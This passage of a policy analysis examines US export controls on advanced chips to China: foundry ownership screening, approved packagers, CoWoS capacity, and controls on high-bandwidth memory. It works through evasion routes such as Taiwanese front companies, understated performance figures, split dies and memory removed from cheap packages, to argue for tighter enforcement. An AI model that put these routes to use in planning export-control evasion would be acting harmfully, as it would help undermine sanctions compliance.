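The sudden start made the disruption worse. An advanced wafer takes around three months to make, so TSMC had probably started many of the affected wafers in August or September under the old rules. Morrison Foerster notes a 30-day grace period, but it covers qualifying shipments already on their way, not half-finished wafers.

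Samsung probably has more to lose than TSMC. TSMC can give the freed capacity to other customers, but Samsung has struggled to fill its lines, so a customer like Baidu is harder to replace. South Korean packaging companies may also lose work. ETNews counts six South Korean firms among the 24 approved packagers and testers, including Samsung itself, Nepes and Doosan Tesna. Since November, their signature no longer helps a Chinese designer.

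### Licences, retaliation and possible revisions

As of early December 2026, neither BIS nor the foundries appear to have announced a licence for any of the halted chips. 박 reports that an industry source told the Financial Times the US government would probably license consumer phone chips, but that the wait could disrupt production considerably. US agencies are supposed to resolve or escalate an application within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for information from the applicant. If a foundry won't start wafers without a licence, manufacturing adds about three months. A six-month delay would be hard to manage for a phone maker that releases a new processor every year.

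China has warned of retaliation, according to a headline in The Straits Times, but it does not appear to have acted against TSMC or Samsung over the pauses. BIS hasn't revised the foundry provisions. It is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027, and chipmakers will presumably use them to ask for relief for phone and car chips. Congress may oppose that relief. Moolenaar welcomed the rule as an important step on the day of its release (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

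### Phone, television and car chips

The new restriction reaches far beyond AI. It covers 16 nm and 14 nm nodes, which are about a decade old, and threatens chips for phones, televisions and cars (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). Most phone chips were previously allowed because of their transistor count, not their stated purpose, so some news reports are imprecise when they describe the change as the end of an exemption for chips with non-AI uses.

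The case for restricting single 16 nm dies is weak. A 16 nm die as large as the H200's would have at most about 24 billion transistors. If it delivered 200 TPP per billion transistors, as the H200 and Google's TPU v4 do, its TPP would be about 4,700 and its performance density about 5.8. Both figures are just under the limits for 3A090.a, and real dies never reach the maximum transistor density across their whole area. Several such dies in one package could exceed the limits, but together they would also exceed 30 billion transistors and fail the old transistor test. BIS could therefore let Chinese designers keep using that test for packages with one 16 nm or 14 nm die and no HBM, at very little risk.

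The rule may hurt Chinese phone makers less than the headlines suggest. The Financial Times listed Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo among the phone brands whose processors TSMC makes, according to the Russian state outlet 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *英媒：台积电与三星公司因美国限制暂停部分对华供货* (2026). But most of these brands' phones use processors from Qualcomm or MediaTek, which are approved designers and can still vouch for their chips when the phones are Chinese. The rule mainly hurts Chinese companies that design their own processors, as Xiaomi does.

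Car chips vary more. A simple controller has far fewer than 30 billion transistors and was easy to clear before November. But the Chinese carmaker Nio says its self-driving processor has more than 50 billion, so the transistor test would not have cleared it either.

### A phone processor and a disguised AI chip

Since November, TSMC has needed a licence to ship Xiaomi's XRING O1, a harmless chip, because Xiaomi's headquarters are in Beijing. The speed of the chip's AI unit makes no difference. Xiaomi gives that speed as 44 trillion operations per second. If that is for 8-bit numbers, as is usual for phones, the chip's TPP is 44 × 8, or about 350, less than a quarter of the lowest threshold for a data centre chip. The chip also passes the transistor test.

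Suppose a designer describes a 7 nm die as a video processor. The die measures 500 square millimetres and has 25 billion transistors and connections for HBM. At 200 units of TPP per billion transistors, it has a TPP of 5,000 and a performance density of 10, so it belongs in 3A090.a. It fails at first because the quick estimate from its area gives about 45 billion transistors, but the foundry can clear it after counting 25 billion in the design file. A hundred thousand of these chips would have about as much computing power as 32,000 H200s.

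If the designer is openly Chinese, the November rule stops this chip and the foundry doesn't have to understand the design. But when a Chinese company places the order through a front company in Taiwan, the foundry has to discover the real owner, because otherwise the customer looks like any other Taiwanese start-up and can still use the transistor test.

A hidden owner can do even better by avoiding the transistor test. Suppose the front company orders a die like the one in Huawei's Ascend processors, with 44 billion transistors on 665 square millimetres. The count would stop it. But until the end of 2026 a Taiwanese company that meets the conditions for an authorized designer can state the chip's speed itself. It could claim a TPP of 3,500 instead of the true 6,250 or so, which would put the density at 5.3 and the chip outside 3A090.a. The results are:

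| Order | Judged by transistor count | Judged by owner and location |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's phone processor | Cleared | Needs a licence |
| AI chip with 25 billion transistors, openly Chinese designer | Cleared | Needs a licence |
| The same AI chip, front company in Taiwan, owner discovered | Cleared | Needs a licence |
| The same AI chip, front company in Taiwan, owner hidden | Cleared | Cleared |
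| Ascend-type die with 44 billion transistors, owner hidden | Stopped | Cleared with a false datasheet |

Ownership screening therefore works best against customers, such as Sophgo, that don't hide their ownership. Under the November rule, TSMC could not have made Sophgo's die without a licence, even if the die had few enough transistors to stay within the limit. The rule also doesn't weaken as chips improve, whereas BIS has scheduled increases in the transistor limits for packages without HBM.

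Starting in 2027, the Taiwanese front company will be able to vouch for its chip only if it has applied to BIS for approval, and then only for a limited time. Without approval, it will eventually have to rely on the transistor test, which the Ascend-type die will fail. The smaller die, with 25 billion transistors, will still pass, which is another reason for BIS to lower the limit for packages with HBM.

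For phone chips, BIS could approve a design instead of a company. A foundry can easily tell whether the design file for a new order is identical to one it has used before. If US engineers examined the XRING O1 once and BIS licensed that exact file, TSMC could make as many as Xiaomi wanted, and any change to the design would need a new review. But chipmakers often revise their designs, sometimes just to fix a bug, and BIS has few people who can read a chip layout.

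### Finding the real owner

A company's location is public record, but its ownership often isn't. Someone can hold shares on another person's behalf, or own a company through a chain of others in places that keep shareholders secret. In March 2025 Taiwanese investigators said that SMIC had used a Samoan company as cover to open a business in Taiwan and recruit engineers there, even though Taiwan screens Chinese investment closely. A foundry has no power to search an office or demand bank records, so it is less likely than a government to find an owner who wants to stay hidden.

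Ownership can also be hard to classify even when it is disclosed. Suppose a Shenzhen fund owns 45% of a Taiwanese designer and the founders own the rest. An ultimate parent is normally the company at the top of a chain of control, so this designer may not have one in China. But the fund could still have a veto over the budget or be the chip's only customer. TSMC's reported decision to check major shareholders as well as parents suggests that the company sees this problem. BIS also expects foundries to look for direct and indirect Chinese ownership or control when complying with the new data centre restrictions.

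US policy on ownership is inconsistent, though. In early November BIS extended the suspension of its rule on affiliates of listed companies (DIGITIMES, *US-China trade truce gains breathing room*, 2026), and within two weeks it introduced a different ownership test for foundries. The suspension matters little for a 7 nm processor, because a Chinese parent triggers the licence requirement whether or not the parent is on the Entity List. It matters more for chips outside the advanced category, where a half-owned affiliate of a listed company can still buy items that the listed company can't.

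Stricter screening will also make foundries more likely to refuse honest customers. A Taiwanese start-up with a founder from Shanghai and an investor in Hong Kong may have no Chinese parent, but proving that takes time. BIS could reduce this problem by checking owners itself and giving foundries a reliable answer, which is roughly what the approved list does. However, BIS would need to work much faster than it has so far.

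The details of an order can reveal an owner missing from company registers. In January 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that TSMC had dropped PowerAIR, a customer in Singapore, after a review raised concerns that its chips might be going to Huawei. A front company can hide its shareholders, but it still has to tell the foundry where to send the dies, and somebody has to package them with memory. This is why TSMC's new checks on packaging companies and shipping routes are useful. If a small Taiwanese designer wants bare AI dies sent to a freight warehouse, TSMC has grounds to refuse the order without learning who owns the designer.

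## Packaging as a second checkpoint

A foundry that ships bare dies may not know what the finished processor will contain, but the packager does. A rule that applies to packagers therefore gives regulators a second chance to stop a chip the foundry has let through.

### How CoWoS and its alternatives work

A large AI processor needs far more connections to its memory than ordinary packaging can provide. Each of the H200's six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has 1,024 data connections, and the newest generation, HBM4, has 2,048 per stack. CoWoS carries these connections on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon underneath the processor and the memory.

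TSMC makes the interposers on a separate wafer. An interposer for the H200 has no transistors, only layers of wiring less than a micrometre wide and copper-filled holes that run through the silicon. TSMC tests the processor wafers, cuts them up and discards the faulty dies. It then places the good dies and the memory stacks on the interposer wafer, where thousands of tiny solder bumps connect them to the wiring. This step is the "chip on wafer" part of the name.

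Next, TSMC fills the gaps with resin, grinds down the back of the interposer until the copper shows, and adds larger bumps there. It cuts the wafer into modules and solders each one to a substrate, a small board of resin and copper that spreads the connections far enough apart to attach to a server's circuit board. By common industry estimates, one wafer holds about 29 interposers for a processor like the H200, but only about 16 for Nvidia's Blackwell processors, which have two full-size dies and eight memory stacks.

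Chen (2026) puts the yield of these modules above 98% in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, a report on TSMC's May 2026 technology forum. By comparison, the estimated yield for Huawei's 910C is 75 to 80%.

Intel's alternative, EMIB (Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge), replaces the interposer with small strips of silicon buried in the substrate, under the edges where two dies meet or where a die meets its memory. Only those strips carry the fine wiring. EMIB uses much less silicon and makes very large packages easier to build. In 2025 Intel arranged for the packaging company Amkor to offer it too.

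Most chips need neither technology. In ordinary flip-chip packaging, the packager turns the die face down and solders it directly to the substrate, whose wires are too coarse for HBM but good enough for a phone processor. Flip-chip packaging is also good enough for some AI chips, such as Nvidia's L4, which falls under 3A090.a and uses graphics memory on the surrounding board instead of HBM. It can also join several logic dies, as AMD has done in its server processors since 2017, though the links between them are slower than those on an interposer.

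### Two harmless dies in one package

AMD's MI300X, a 2023 AI processor, shows how little one die can reveal about the finished product. Its compute dies measure about 115 square millimetres each. Published estimates of TSMC's 5 nm density imply that each has at most 16 to 20 billion transistors, so on its own it would fall below the 30 billion limit. The finished package contains eight of these dies, four larger ones underneath them and eight HBM stacks, and has 153 billion transistors. AMD is an approved designer and can vouch for its chips, but an unknown company could split up a processor the same way.

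Suppose a Taiwanese company that isn't on any US list orders a 16 nm die of 600 square millimetres with 16 billion transistors and a total processing performance (TPP) of 3,000. It plans to put two of these dies in each package.

| | One die | Two dies in one package |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors, counted from the design file | 16 billion | 32 billion |
| Transistors, estimated from area and node | 17.4 billion | 34.8 billion |
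| TPP | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Performance density | 5 | 5 |
| In 3A090.a? | No | Yes |
| Below 30 billion? | Yes | No |

TSMC would be right to say that the single die is outside 3A090.a, though it could still fall under 3A090.b, which has lighter restrictions. The pair belongs in 3A090.a because the speeds of the two dies are added together. If TSMC packages the chip itself, it can count the transistors in both dies and stop the order. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepts a foundry's own statement in such cases because a foundry that does the packaging knows what the final product contains.

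In January, the limit for packages without HBM rises to 35 billion. Despite its TPP of 6,000, the pair in the table would then pass by either method if the designer used graphics memory, but it would still fail with HBM.

The designer could also leave the dies in separate packages and connect them on a circuit board. US rules would normally treat them as two chips, each outside 3A090.a, and a packager would have nothing to report. The connection would be slower and use more power, which matters a lot when training large models but less when each chip can run a smaller model by itself.

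BIS tightened the foundry rule in November 2026, apparently to stop this sort of splitting. According to ETNews, the change was aimed at Chinese-funded front companies in South-East Asia that divide a design so that each part stays under the transistor limit, then have Taiwanese or South Korean foundries make the parts. A front company in Taiwan with a hidden Chinese owner can still try this, so the packager's count remains important there.

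### When the wafers go to an outside packager

If the Taiwanese company chooses an approved outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT) instead, the OSAT must attest to the transistor count before it receives the wafers. It works from the designer's assembly drawing, which shows where each die and memory stack will go.

The drawing shows how many dies are in the package but not how many transistors each die has. To estimate that, the OSAT needs the die's area and process node. For a more exact count, it needs the design file, which it doesn't normally receive. The Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS that an OSAT can't give an accurate statement without technical details from the foundry. Neither company can calculate the total alone, so the foundry supplies the transistor count for one die and the OSAT multiplies it by the number of dies in the package.

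The wafers arrive with an electronic map of the dies that passed the foundry's tests. The HBM usually comes separately from the memory maker or the designer. The OSAT handles every important part as it assembles and tests the chips, so it can see whether the designer changed the plan. The presumption also applies to the OSAT, so the count must still be below the limit when the finished chips leave.

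Hardly anyone outside an OSAT checks its transistor counts. Approved OSATs have to keep records and let US officials inspect their sites, but the quarterly reports to BIS come from foundries and cover only authorized designers. BIS may therefore not know how many chips an OSAT has cleared by transistor count. It has said it could impose reporting requirements on any OSAT that causes concern.

It would be easy to compare the number of dies delivered to an OSAT with the number of chips it ships. A wafer has room for about 90 of the 600-square-millimetre dies in the example. If 80% work, a thousand wafers yield 72,000 good dies. An OSAT that promised one die per package should ship about 70,000 chips, after a few losses. If it ships 35,000, it is either putting two dies in each package or sending half of them somewhere else. Companies that move controlled chips under the Advanced Compute Manufacturing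 exception already have to keep counts like these, and BIS could ask for them whenever an OSAT clears an unfamiliar designer's chip. An inspector could then X-ray a few samples to count the dies in each.

An OSAT that lies can lose its approval. It also risks the same civil fines as a foundry, and a deliberate violation of US export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. Losing approval alone wouldn't hurt a large OSAT much, because customers such as Nvidia vouch for their own chips and could stay. Losing access to US equipment and customers is a more serious threat. TSMC would probably escape punishment if it had relied on the OSAT's statement in good faith, so it has little reason to investigate once it has a signed statement.

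Dies can also be diverted after they leave the foundry. If an approved OSAT forwards bare dies to another company, its original statement no longer describes what will happen to them, and the OSAT has to overcome the presumption again. But the presumption doesn't bind the designer, so once the designer has the bare dies, it can classify each one by its actual speed, which puts the die in the example outside 3A090.a. It can then look for a packager that doesn't ask questions. That packager would break US rules if it shipped the pair without a licence, but BIS would have to find the packager before it could enforce them.

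John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China was worried about this route when he asked in August for confirmation of the foundry rule. He blamed exports of bare dies to unapproved designers outside China for the millions of dies that reached Huawei.

### The approved packagers

The 24 companies on BIS's list of approved OSATs are based in these places:

| Headquarters or main operations | Companies |
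|---|---|
| Taiwan | Ardentec, ASE, Giga Solution, Micro Silicon Electronics, Powertech, Raytek, Sigurd, TSMC, UMC |
| South Korea | Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, Samsung, SFA Semicon, Steco |
| United States | Amkor, GlobalFoundries, IBM, Intel, QP Technologies |
| Elsewhere | Fabrinet (Thailand), HT Micron (Brazil), KESM (Malaysia), Shinko (Japan) |

These companies didn't have to apply. BIS looked for OSATs that were already working on advanced logic chips and weren't in China or the other embargoed countries, and US agencies vetted them using public and government information. Three are based in Thailand, Brazil and Malaysia, which BIS has since singled out as unusually likely to be used for diversion.

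A company that wants to join the list applies to the same committee that approves designers and supplies much the same information. It must have packaged or tested chips before, or have credible plans to do so. The committee also considers how well the applicant's home country controls exports. An approved company must report any change of ownership, and it must ask to leave the list if it can no longer follow the rules.

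Chinese packagers can't apply, although two of them, JCET and Tongfu, are among the four largest OSATs in the world by revenue. JCET's factories in South Korea and Singapore are also excluded because their parent company is Chinese.

Some approved companies, including Ardentec, Doosan Tesna and KESM, mainly test chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association argued that only the company that assembles a package can verify its transistor count, and asked BIS to accept only applicants that design or package chips. This request is sensible because a tester can measure how a chip behaves without needing to know how many dies are in the package.

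The rule also leaves a gap for factories in China. Foundries must do the packaging outside the embargoed countries and Macau, but approved OSATs don't have to, and some of them, such as Amkor, have factories in China. The association asked BIS to let an approved parent company attest to the chips that these sites package. It would be safer for BIS to exclude the sites, since US officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect them.

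More designers will depend on these companies after 31 December 2026, when authorized designers that haven't applied for approval lose the right to vouch for their own chips.

### Who gets CoWoS capacity

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity or each customer's share of it. When asked about competition from EMIB on 16 July 2026, its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, said capacity was still "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

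Outside estimates for this year are fairly close. *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026), which summarizes a Taiwanese report, gives a forecast of about 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. Mizuho Securities raised its 2026 forecast from 120,000 to 140,000, according to *對手看不到車尾燈！* (TechNews, 2026). For 2027, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports market talk of at least 200,000. At 16 Blackwell-sized processors per wafer, 130,000 wafers a month would be enough for about two million processors.

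The split between customers is less certain. In mid-2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would take about 60% of the world's CoWoS wafers in 2026, Broadcom about 15% and AMD about 11%. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports that the bank has since predicted that AMD's share will grow and Nvidia's will shrink in 2027, because AI agents are increasing demand for AMD's processors. Amazon is also sending TSMC more AI chip designs, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*.

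All of these companies are approved designers. If the forecast for 2026 was roughly right, at least 86% of CoWoS wafers go to customers that the US government has vetted. TSMC's compliance staff can therefore focus on the small remainder, and even a modest order from an unfamiliar company should be easy to notice.

### Does the shortage help?

The shortage makes it hard to package a large number of diverted dies unnoticed. Huawei's 2.9 million TSMC dies, for example, each needed an interposer smaller than the H200's, so a wafer might have held 30 to 40 interposers. Packaging all the dies would have taken about 70,000 to 100,000 interposer wafers. Industry estimates put TSMC's CoWoS output in late 2024 at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month, so the job would have used all of it for two or three months. Sophgo could buy the dies because TSMC's 7 nm lines had room, but it could hardly have booked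 that much CoWoS capacity without someone asking what it was for.

A new packager can't fill the gap quickly either. Chen's July report gives lead times of at least seven to nine months for packaging equipment, and the packager must then learn to run the process without ruining expensive memory. TSMC can also charge more while capacity is short. It is considering a 20% increase, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

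But the shortage is also sending orders to other foundries, assembly and test companies, and factories overseas, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*. AsiaAI.FYI names Amkor, UMC and Intel as the alternatives that large designers are considering. All three are on the approved list, so the shortage hasn't yet pushed much work towards packagers that BIS doesn't know.

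Outsourcing packaging to OSATs means that more dies leave TSMC unpackaged. TSMC then doesn't see the finished product, and BIS has to rely on two companies exchanging accurate information instead of one company checking its own work. This matters little for an Nvidia chip. For a start-up's chip, TSMC could reasonably insist on doing the packaging itself or choosing the OSAT, though this will get harder if packaging capacity doubles by 2028 and packagers have to compete for orders.

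Designers may also respond by avoiding CoWoS. A chip with graphics memory, or with a lot of memory on the processor die, needs only flip-chip packaging, which dozens of companies offer. Such chips are usually worse at training the largest models, but they can run trained models well.

### How packagers compare with foundries

Packagers know more about the product than foundries do, because a customer can't easily hide the number of dies or the presence of HBM from the company that assembles them. But a packager still has to trust the designer about how fast the chip is, and it may not know who owns the designer.

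Packaging rules are easier to enforce for chips with HBM than for simpler chips. Outside China, TSMC and a few other companies package most chips with HBM, and nearly all of these companies are approved. Many more companies package simpler chips. US rules cover most of them because they use American equipment, but BIS would have to supervise them all, including small firms in countries where it has few inspectors.

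The packager's other weakness is that it acts after the dies are made. If a foundry turns down a design, the customer can't get the dies made unless it finds another foundry and spends months adapting the layout. A customer refused by a packager already has finished dies, and if the package is simple, moving them to another packager takes only a new substrate and some test runs. The refusal is much more effective if the packager reports it to BIS and holds on to the wafers while officials decide what to do, but BIS's foundry rule doesn't require either step.

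## High-bandwidth memory suppliers as a third checkpoint

A packager can't finish most large AI processors without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and three companies make nearly all of it. If they refuse to sell, they also limit production of processors whose dies come from a Chinese foundry, which the US foundry rules can't do. Memory makers know less about the finished chip than foundries and packagers do, so this wider reach is the main reason to use them as a checkpoint.

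### How HBM works

HBM is made of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The manufacturer etches thousands of narrow holes through each memory die, fills them with copper and grinds the die until it is thinner than a human hair. It then stacks the dies, usually eight or twelve, so that the copper columns line up and signals can travel straight up and down. A buffer die at the bottom connects the stack to the processor, as Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* explains.

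HBM is fast because it has many connections. A module of DDR5, the usual memory in servers, has 64 data connections. If each carries 6.4 billion bits per second, the module delivers 51 gigabytes per second (GB/s). A stack of HBM3 runs its connections at the same speed but has 1,024 of them, so it delivers 819 GB/s, 16 times as much. The newer HBM3E reaches about 1,200 GB/s per stack, and HBM4 about 2,000 or more.

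AI models need this speed because a processor has to read the whole model from memory repeatedly. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. To write one token (a word or part of a word) for one user, an H200 reads all of it, which takes about 15 milliseconds at 4,800 GB/s. The arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the processor spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. Data centres reduce this waiting by serving many users with each reading, but they still need fast memory. With twelve DDR5 modules, about what a large server processor has, each reading would take 114 milliseconds.

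Processors have outpaced their memory for decades. Computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the "memory wall" in 1994, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), which also estimates that HBM now makes up half the production cost of an AI chip.

### The three makers

SK Hynix took 50% of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Counterpoint expects Samsung to take the lead in 2027, after customers responded well to its HBM4, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

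AI Frontiers estimates that the three companies also account for 97% of HBM wafer production. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is trying to join them.

These companies currently lose little by refusing a customer. Counterpoint says that buyers now compete to secure supply instead of negotiating over price, and that most new memory factories won't open until 2028. Samsung was in a weaker position in 2024, when it was struggling to get its best HBM into Nvidia's processors. In August of that year, Reuters reported that Chinese customers had provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half. Samsung therefore had more to lose than SK Hynix from a control on sales to China.

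### What the December 2024 rule covers

Category 3A090.c, the HBM control, depends on a single ratio:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area of the stack or package in square millimetres

The control applies to memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. BIS chose density over bandwidth alone because a designer could get around a limit on each stack's bandwidth by using more small, slow stacks at little extra cost. The rule also covers memory that doesn't follow the industry's HBM standard, so a manufacturer can't avoid it by slightly changing the design and renaming it.

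The Ascend 910C uses HBM2E, a generation that dates from around 2020. At a typical speed, an HBM2E stack delivers 410 GB/s and measures about 10 by 11 millimetres. Its density is 410 ÷ 110, or 3.7, so it needs a licence for China. Typical figures for other kinds of memory give these results:

| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density | Controlled? | Can use the licence exception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
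| GDDR7 graphics memory, one chip | 128 | 168 | 0.8 | No | Not needed |
| HBM2 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | Yes | Yes |
| HBM2E | 410 | 110 | 3.7 | Yes | No |
| HBM3E | 1,200 | 121 | 9.9 | Yes | No |

The licence requirement is narrower than the one for processors. Under the December 2024 rule, a seller needs a licence to send HBM to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of them. BIS applies a presumption of denial to shipments to Chinese companies and a presumption of approval to shipments to others, such as an American company with a packaging plant in China. SK Hynix can ship to a Taiwanese packager without a licence if it has no reason to think the memory is for a Chinese company.

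A licence exception covers stacks with a density below 3.3, which in practice means HBM2 or memory of a similar age. The seller must come from the United States or a close partner such as South Korea. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the designer of the finished package must buy the memory directly, and the seller must ship it straight to the packaging site. The regulation also rules out distributors and packaging at any Chinese site that makes advanced chips.

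Under the exception, a packaging site that doesn't belong to a US or allied company must return the finished packages to the memory seller, who checks that they contain as many stacks as it sent. If more than 1% are missing, the seller has to find out why before it ships anything further to that designer or packager. If it can't, it must report the discrepancy to BIS within 60 days.

Once a packager has joined memory to a processor, 3A090.c no longer applies if the package mainly does processing, and only the speed of the processor matters. BIS reasoned that its controls on the finished product were sufficient. But the definition of 3A090.a doesn't count memory, so a package with a very weak processor can carry any amount of HBM and still avoid that category.

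### Stock from before the control

BIS announced the control on 2 December 2024 and gave companies until 31 December to comply. US officials had been signalling it for about nine months by then, according to AI Frontiers, and Chinese companies used the time to buy high-bandwidth memory.

In April 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million HBM stacks. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports a later SemiAnalysis breakdown in which 11.4 million came from Samsung, including 7 million shipped in the month before the control took effect. AI Frontiers attributes all 13 million to Samsung and names Baidu as a buyer alongside Huawei. These figures seem to come from the same SemiAnalysis research, so their agreement on the total adds little confidence.

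Most of these purchases could have been legal. Before 31 December, Samsung needed no licence to sell HBM to an ordinary Chinese company, though the footnote 1 rule required one for sales to Huawei. Samsung and SK Hynix both said they stopped doing business with Huawei after the restrictions, according to a news report KevinK posted in *TechInsights Teardown* on the industry forum SemiWiki. If that is right, Huawei bought its stock through other companies, as it did with its TSMC dies, but nobody has published the invoices.

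Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights took apart samples of the Ascend 910C and found older-generation memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The SemiWiki post identifies the memory as HBM2E and says the two makers' stacks were in separate samples. A stockpile would likely contain older memory, but the samples don't show when Huawei bought it or how many processors use each brand.

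Each 910C has eight stacks, so 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million processors, or 1.2 to 1.3 million if 20 to 25% fail in packaging. SemiAnalysis expected the stock to run out by the end of 2025. Its shipment estimates allow a rough check. Patel and colleagues estimated shipments of 1.3 million processors for 2024 and 2025 together. With four stacks in each 910B and eight in each 910C, these needed about 8 million stacks, or roughly 10 million with packaging losses. That leaves around 3 million stacks, which Baidu and other companies may have bought or used.

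No good public estimate exists of what remains in December 2026. Epoch AI calls HBM the main bottleneck in Huawei's production. Leftover HBM2E would poorly suit Huawei's newer processors, which need faster memory. Huawei now ships HBM under its own name without saying who makes it, and no Chinese company yet produces HBM in volume, according to Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*. A teardown of Huawei's stacks could help identify the manufacturer.

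### Memory removed from other chips

Some HBM seems to have reached China after the control took effect, through the rule on finished packages. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues described how a company bought HBM2E and had it packaged beside a cheap 16 nm die, so that the product fell below the limits on processing speed. Buyers in China could then remove the memory and use it in AI processors. AI Frontiers reports that SemiAnalysis later judged this route closed, because the revenues of the companies involved had returned to normal.

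In November 2026 The Information reported that the practice was continuing with newer memory. Many stacks break when workshops remove them. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises the report, which also says that Huawei told customers its coming Ascend 960DT would mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and asked some to find the memory themselves. Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix added that it had not supplied Huawei since 2020.

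The evidence for the November report is thin. TechRadar pointed out that the report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. It is consistent with either a few thousand stacks or a few million, and only the larger number would matter much to China's AI industry.

The prices are a little more informative. A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that one HBM3E unit cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Memory has become more expensive everywhere, but not by that much. At Counterpoint's average DRAM price of $1.90 per gigabit, the 36 gigabytes in a large HBM3E stack would cost about $550. At the broker's price, eight stacks would cost $32,000, which is about the commonly estimated price of a whole H200. If the broker's figure is typical, smugglers are not bringing in nearly enough to meet demand.

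BIS may already have the power to punish this trade. The exclusion applies only where the package's dominant function is processing, which would be hard to argue for a package whose processor nobody wants. But an inspector would have to notice the package among many legitimate ones. AI Frontiers suggests warning chipmakers and packagers about memory that is easy to remove, which would help honest companies.

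A minimum ratio of processing speed to memory bandwidth would be too easy to meet, because adding a phone-class AI unit to a die costs very little. BIS could instead require a licence for any package with HBM that goes to China or a Chinese company, however slow the processor, unless it comes from an approved designer. Some network equipment and programmable chips would need licences too, but few consumer products would.

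### Changes in 2026

The January 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 licences to China also limits the total memory bandwidth of finished processors to less than 6,500 GB/s, according to Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The H200 is within that limit. Each H200 contains six stacks of HBM3E, so a licence for 100,000 of them would also allow 600,000 stacks into China, of a kind that BIS would almost certainly refuse to let Samsung sell there separately.

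Allowing H200 sales to China can be consistent with restricting HBM sold separately, because a Chinese company that buys an H200 gets a fast processor without helping Huawei build its own. AI Frontiers notes that the U.S. government partly meant the sales to draw customers away from Huawei. That strategy depends on keeping separately sold HBM scarce.

The November 2026 rule did little about memory. Its new control on data centres that serve Chinese companies leaves out 3A090.c, as Morrison Foerster points out, and the rule's opening summary doesn't mention HBM. BIS doesn't appear to have closed the gap for memory in finished packages. A temporary licence that lets some manufacturers use HBM in Chinese factories is due to end on 31 December 2026, under terms BIS set in 2024.

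The Chinese government clearly wants the HBM export control removed. In trade talks, it pushed for looser HBM restrictions rather than for lithography machines or access to TSMC, The Decoder reports. BIS could therefore come under pressure to give up the control in negotiations, much as it suspended its rule on affiliates of listed companies.

### Counting processors by their memory

Memory shipments can also show how many AI processors the world is making, even if designers keep their numbers secret:

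maximum number of processors = HBM stacks shipped ÷ stacks per processor

The research firm TrendForce forecast in 2025 that the three makers would ship more than 30 billion gigabits of HBM in 2026. That would be about 104 million stacks if every stack held 36 gigabytes (288 gigabits), or 156 million if every stack held 24 gigabytes. Nvidia's Blackwell processors use eight stacks each, its H200 uses six, and Huawei's 910B uses four.

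| Stacks per processor | 104 million stacks | 156 million stacks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13 million | 20 million |
| 6 | 17 million | 26 million |
| 4 | 26 million | 39 million |

The top row is probably closest to the truth, because most of the memory goes into large processors. It also roughly fits the packaging estimates. TSMC's CoWoS capacity is forecast to be enough for about 25 million Blackwell-sized processors a year by the end of 2026, but lower for most of that year.

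Uncertainty about the size of the stacks accounts for most of this range. The makers know the size exactly, and TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) tracks each maker's output and layers per stack for its subscribers. The forecast may also be too low, since it is more than a year old and memory makers have been expanding quickly. If so, the true maximum is higher than the table shows.

The real number of AI processors is also smaller than the maximum because some stacks break in packaging and others go into network equipment or scientific computers. Stockpiling can make the maximum for a single year too high or too low. Huawei, for example, bought most of its memory in 2024 and was still using it a year later. A running total over several years is more reliable, but it still misses processors that use Chinese-made HBM or none.

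A worldwide total of memory stacks is too coarse to reveal smuggling. If 1% of 120 million stacks went missing, the missing 1.2 million would be enough for 150,000 processors with eight stacks each, yet an analyst could easily mistake the gap for packaging losses. Checking each customer separately works much better. A small designer that buys 200,000 stacks and puts two in each package should be able to account for nearly 100,000 packages and show that it has real buyers for processors of that speed.

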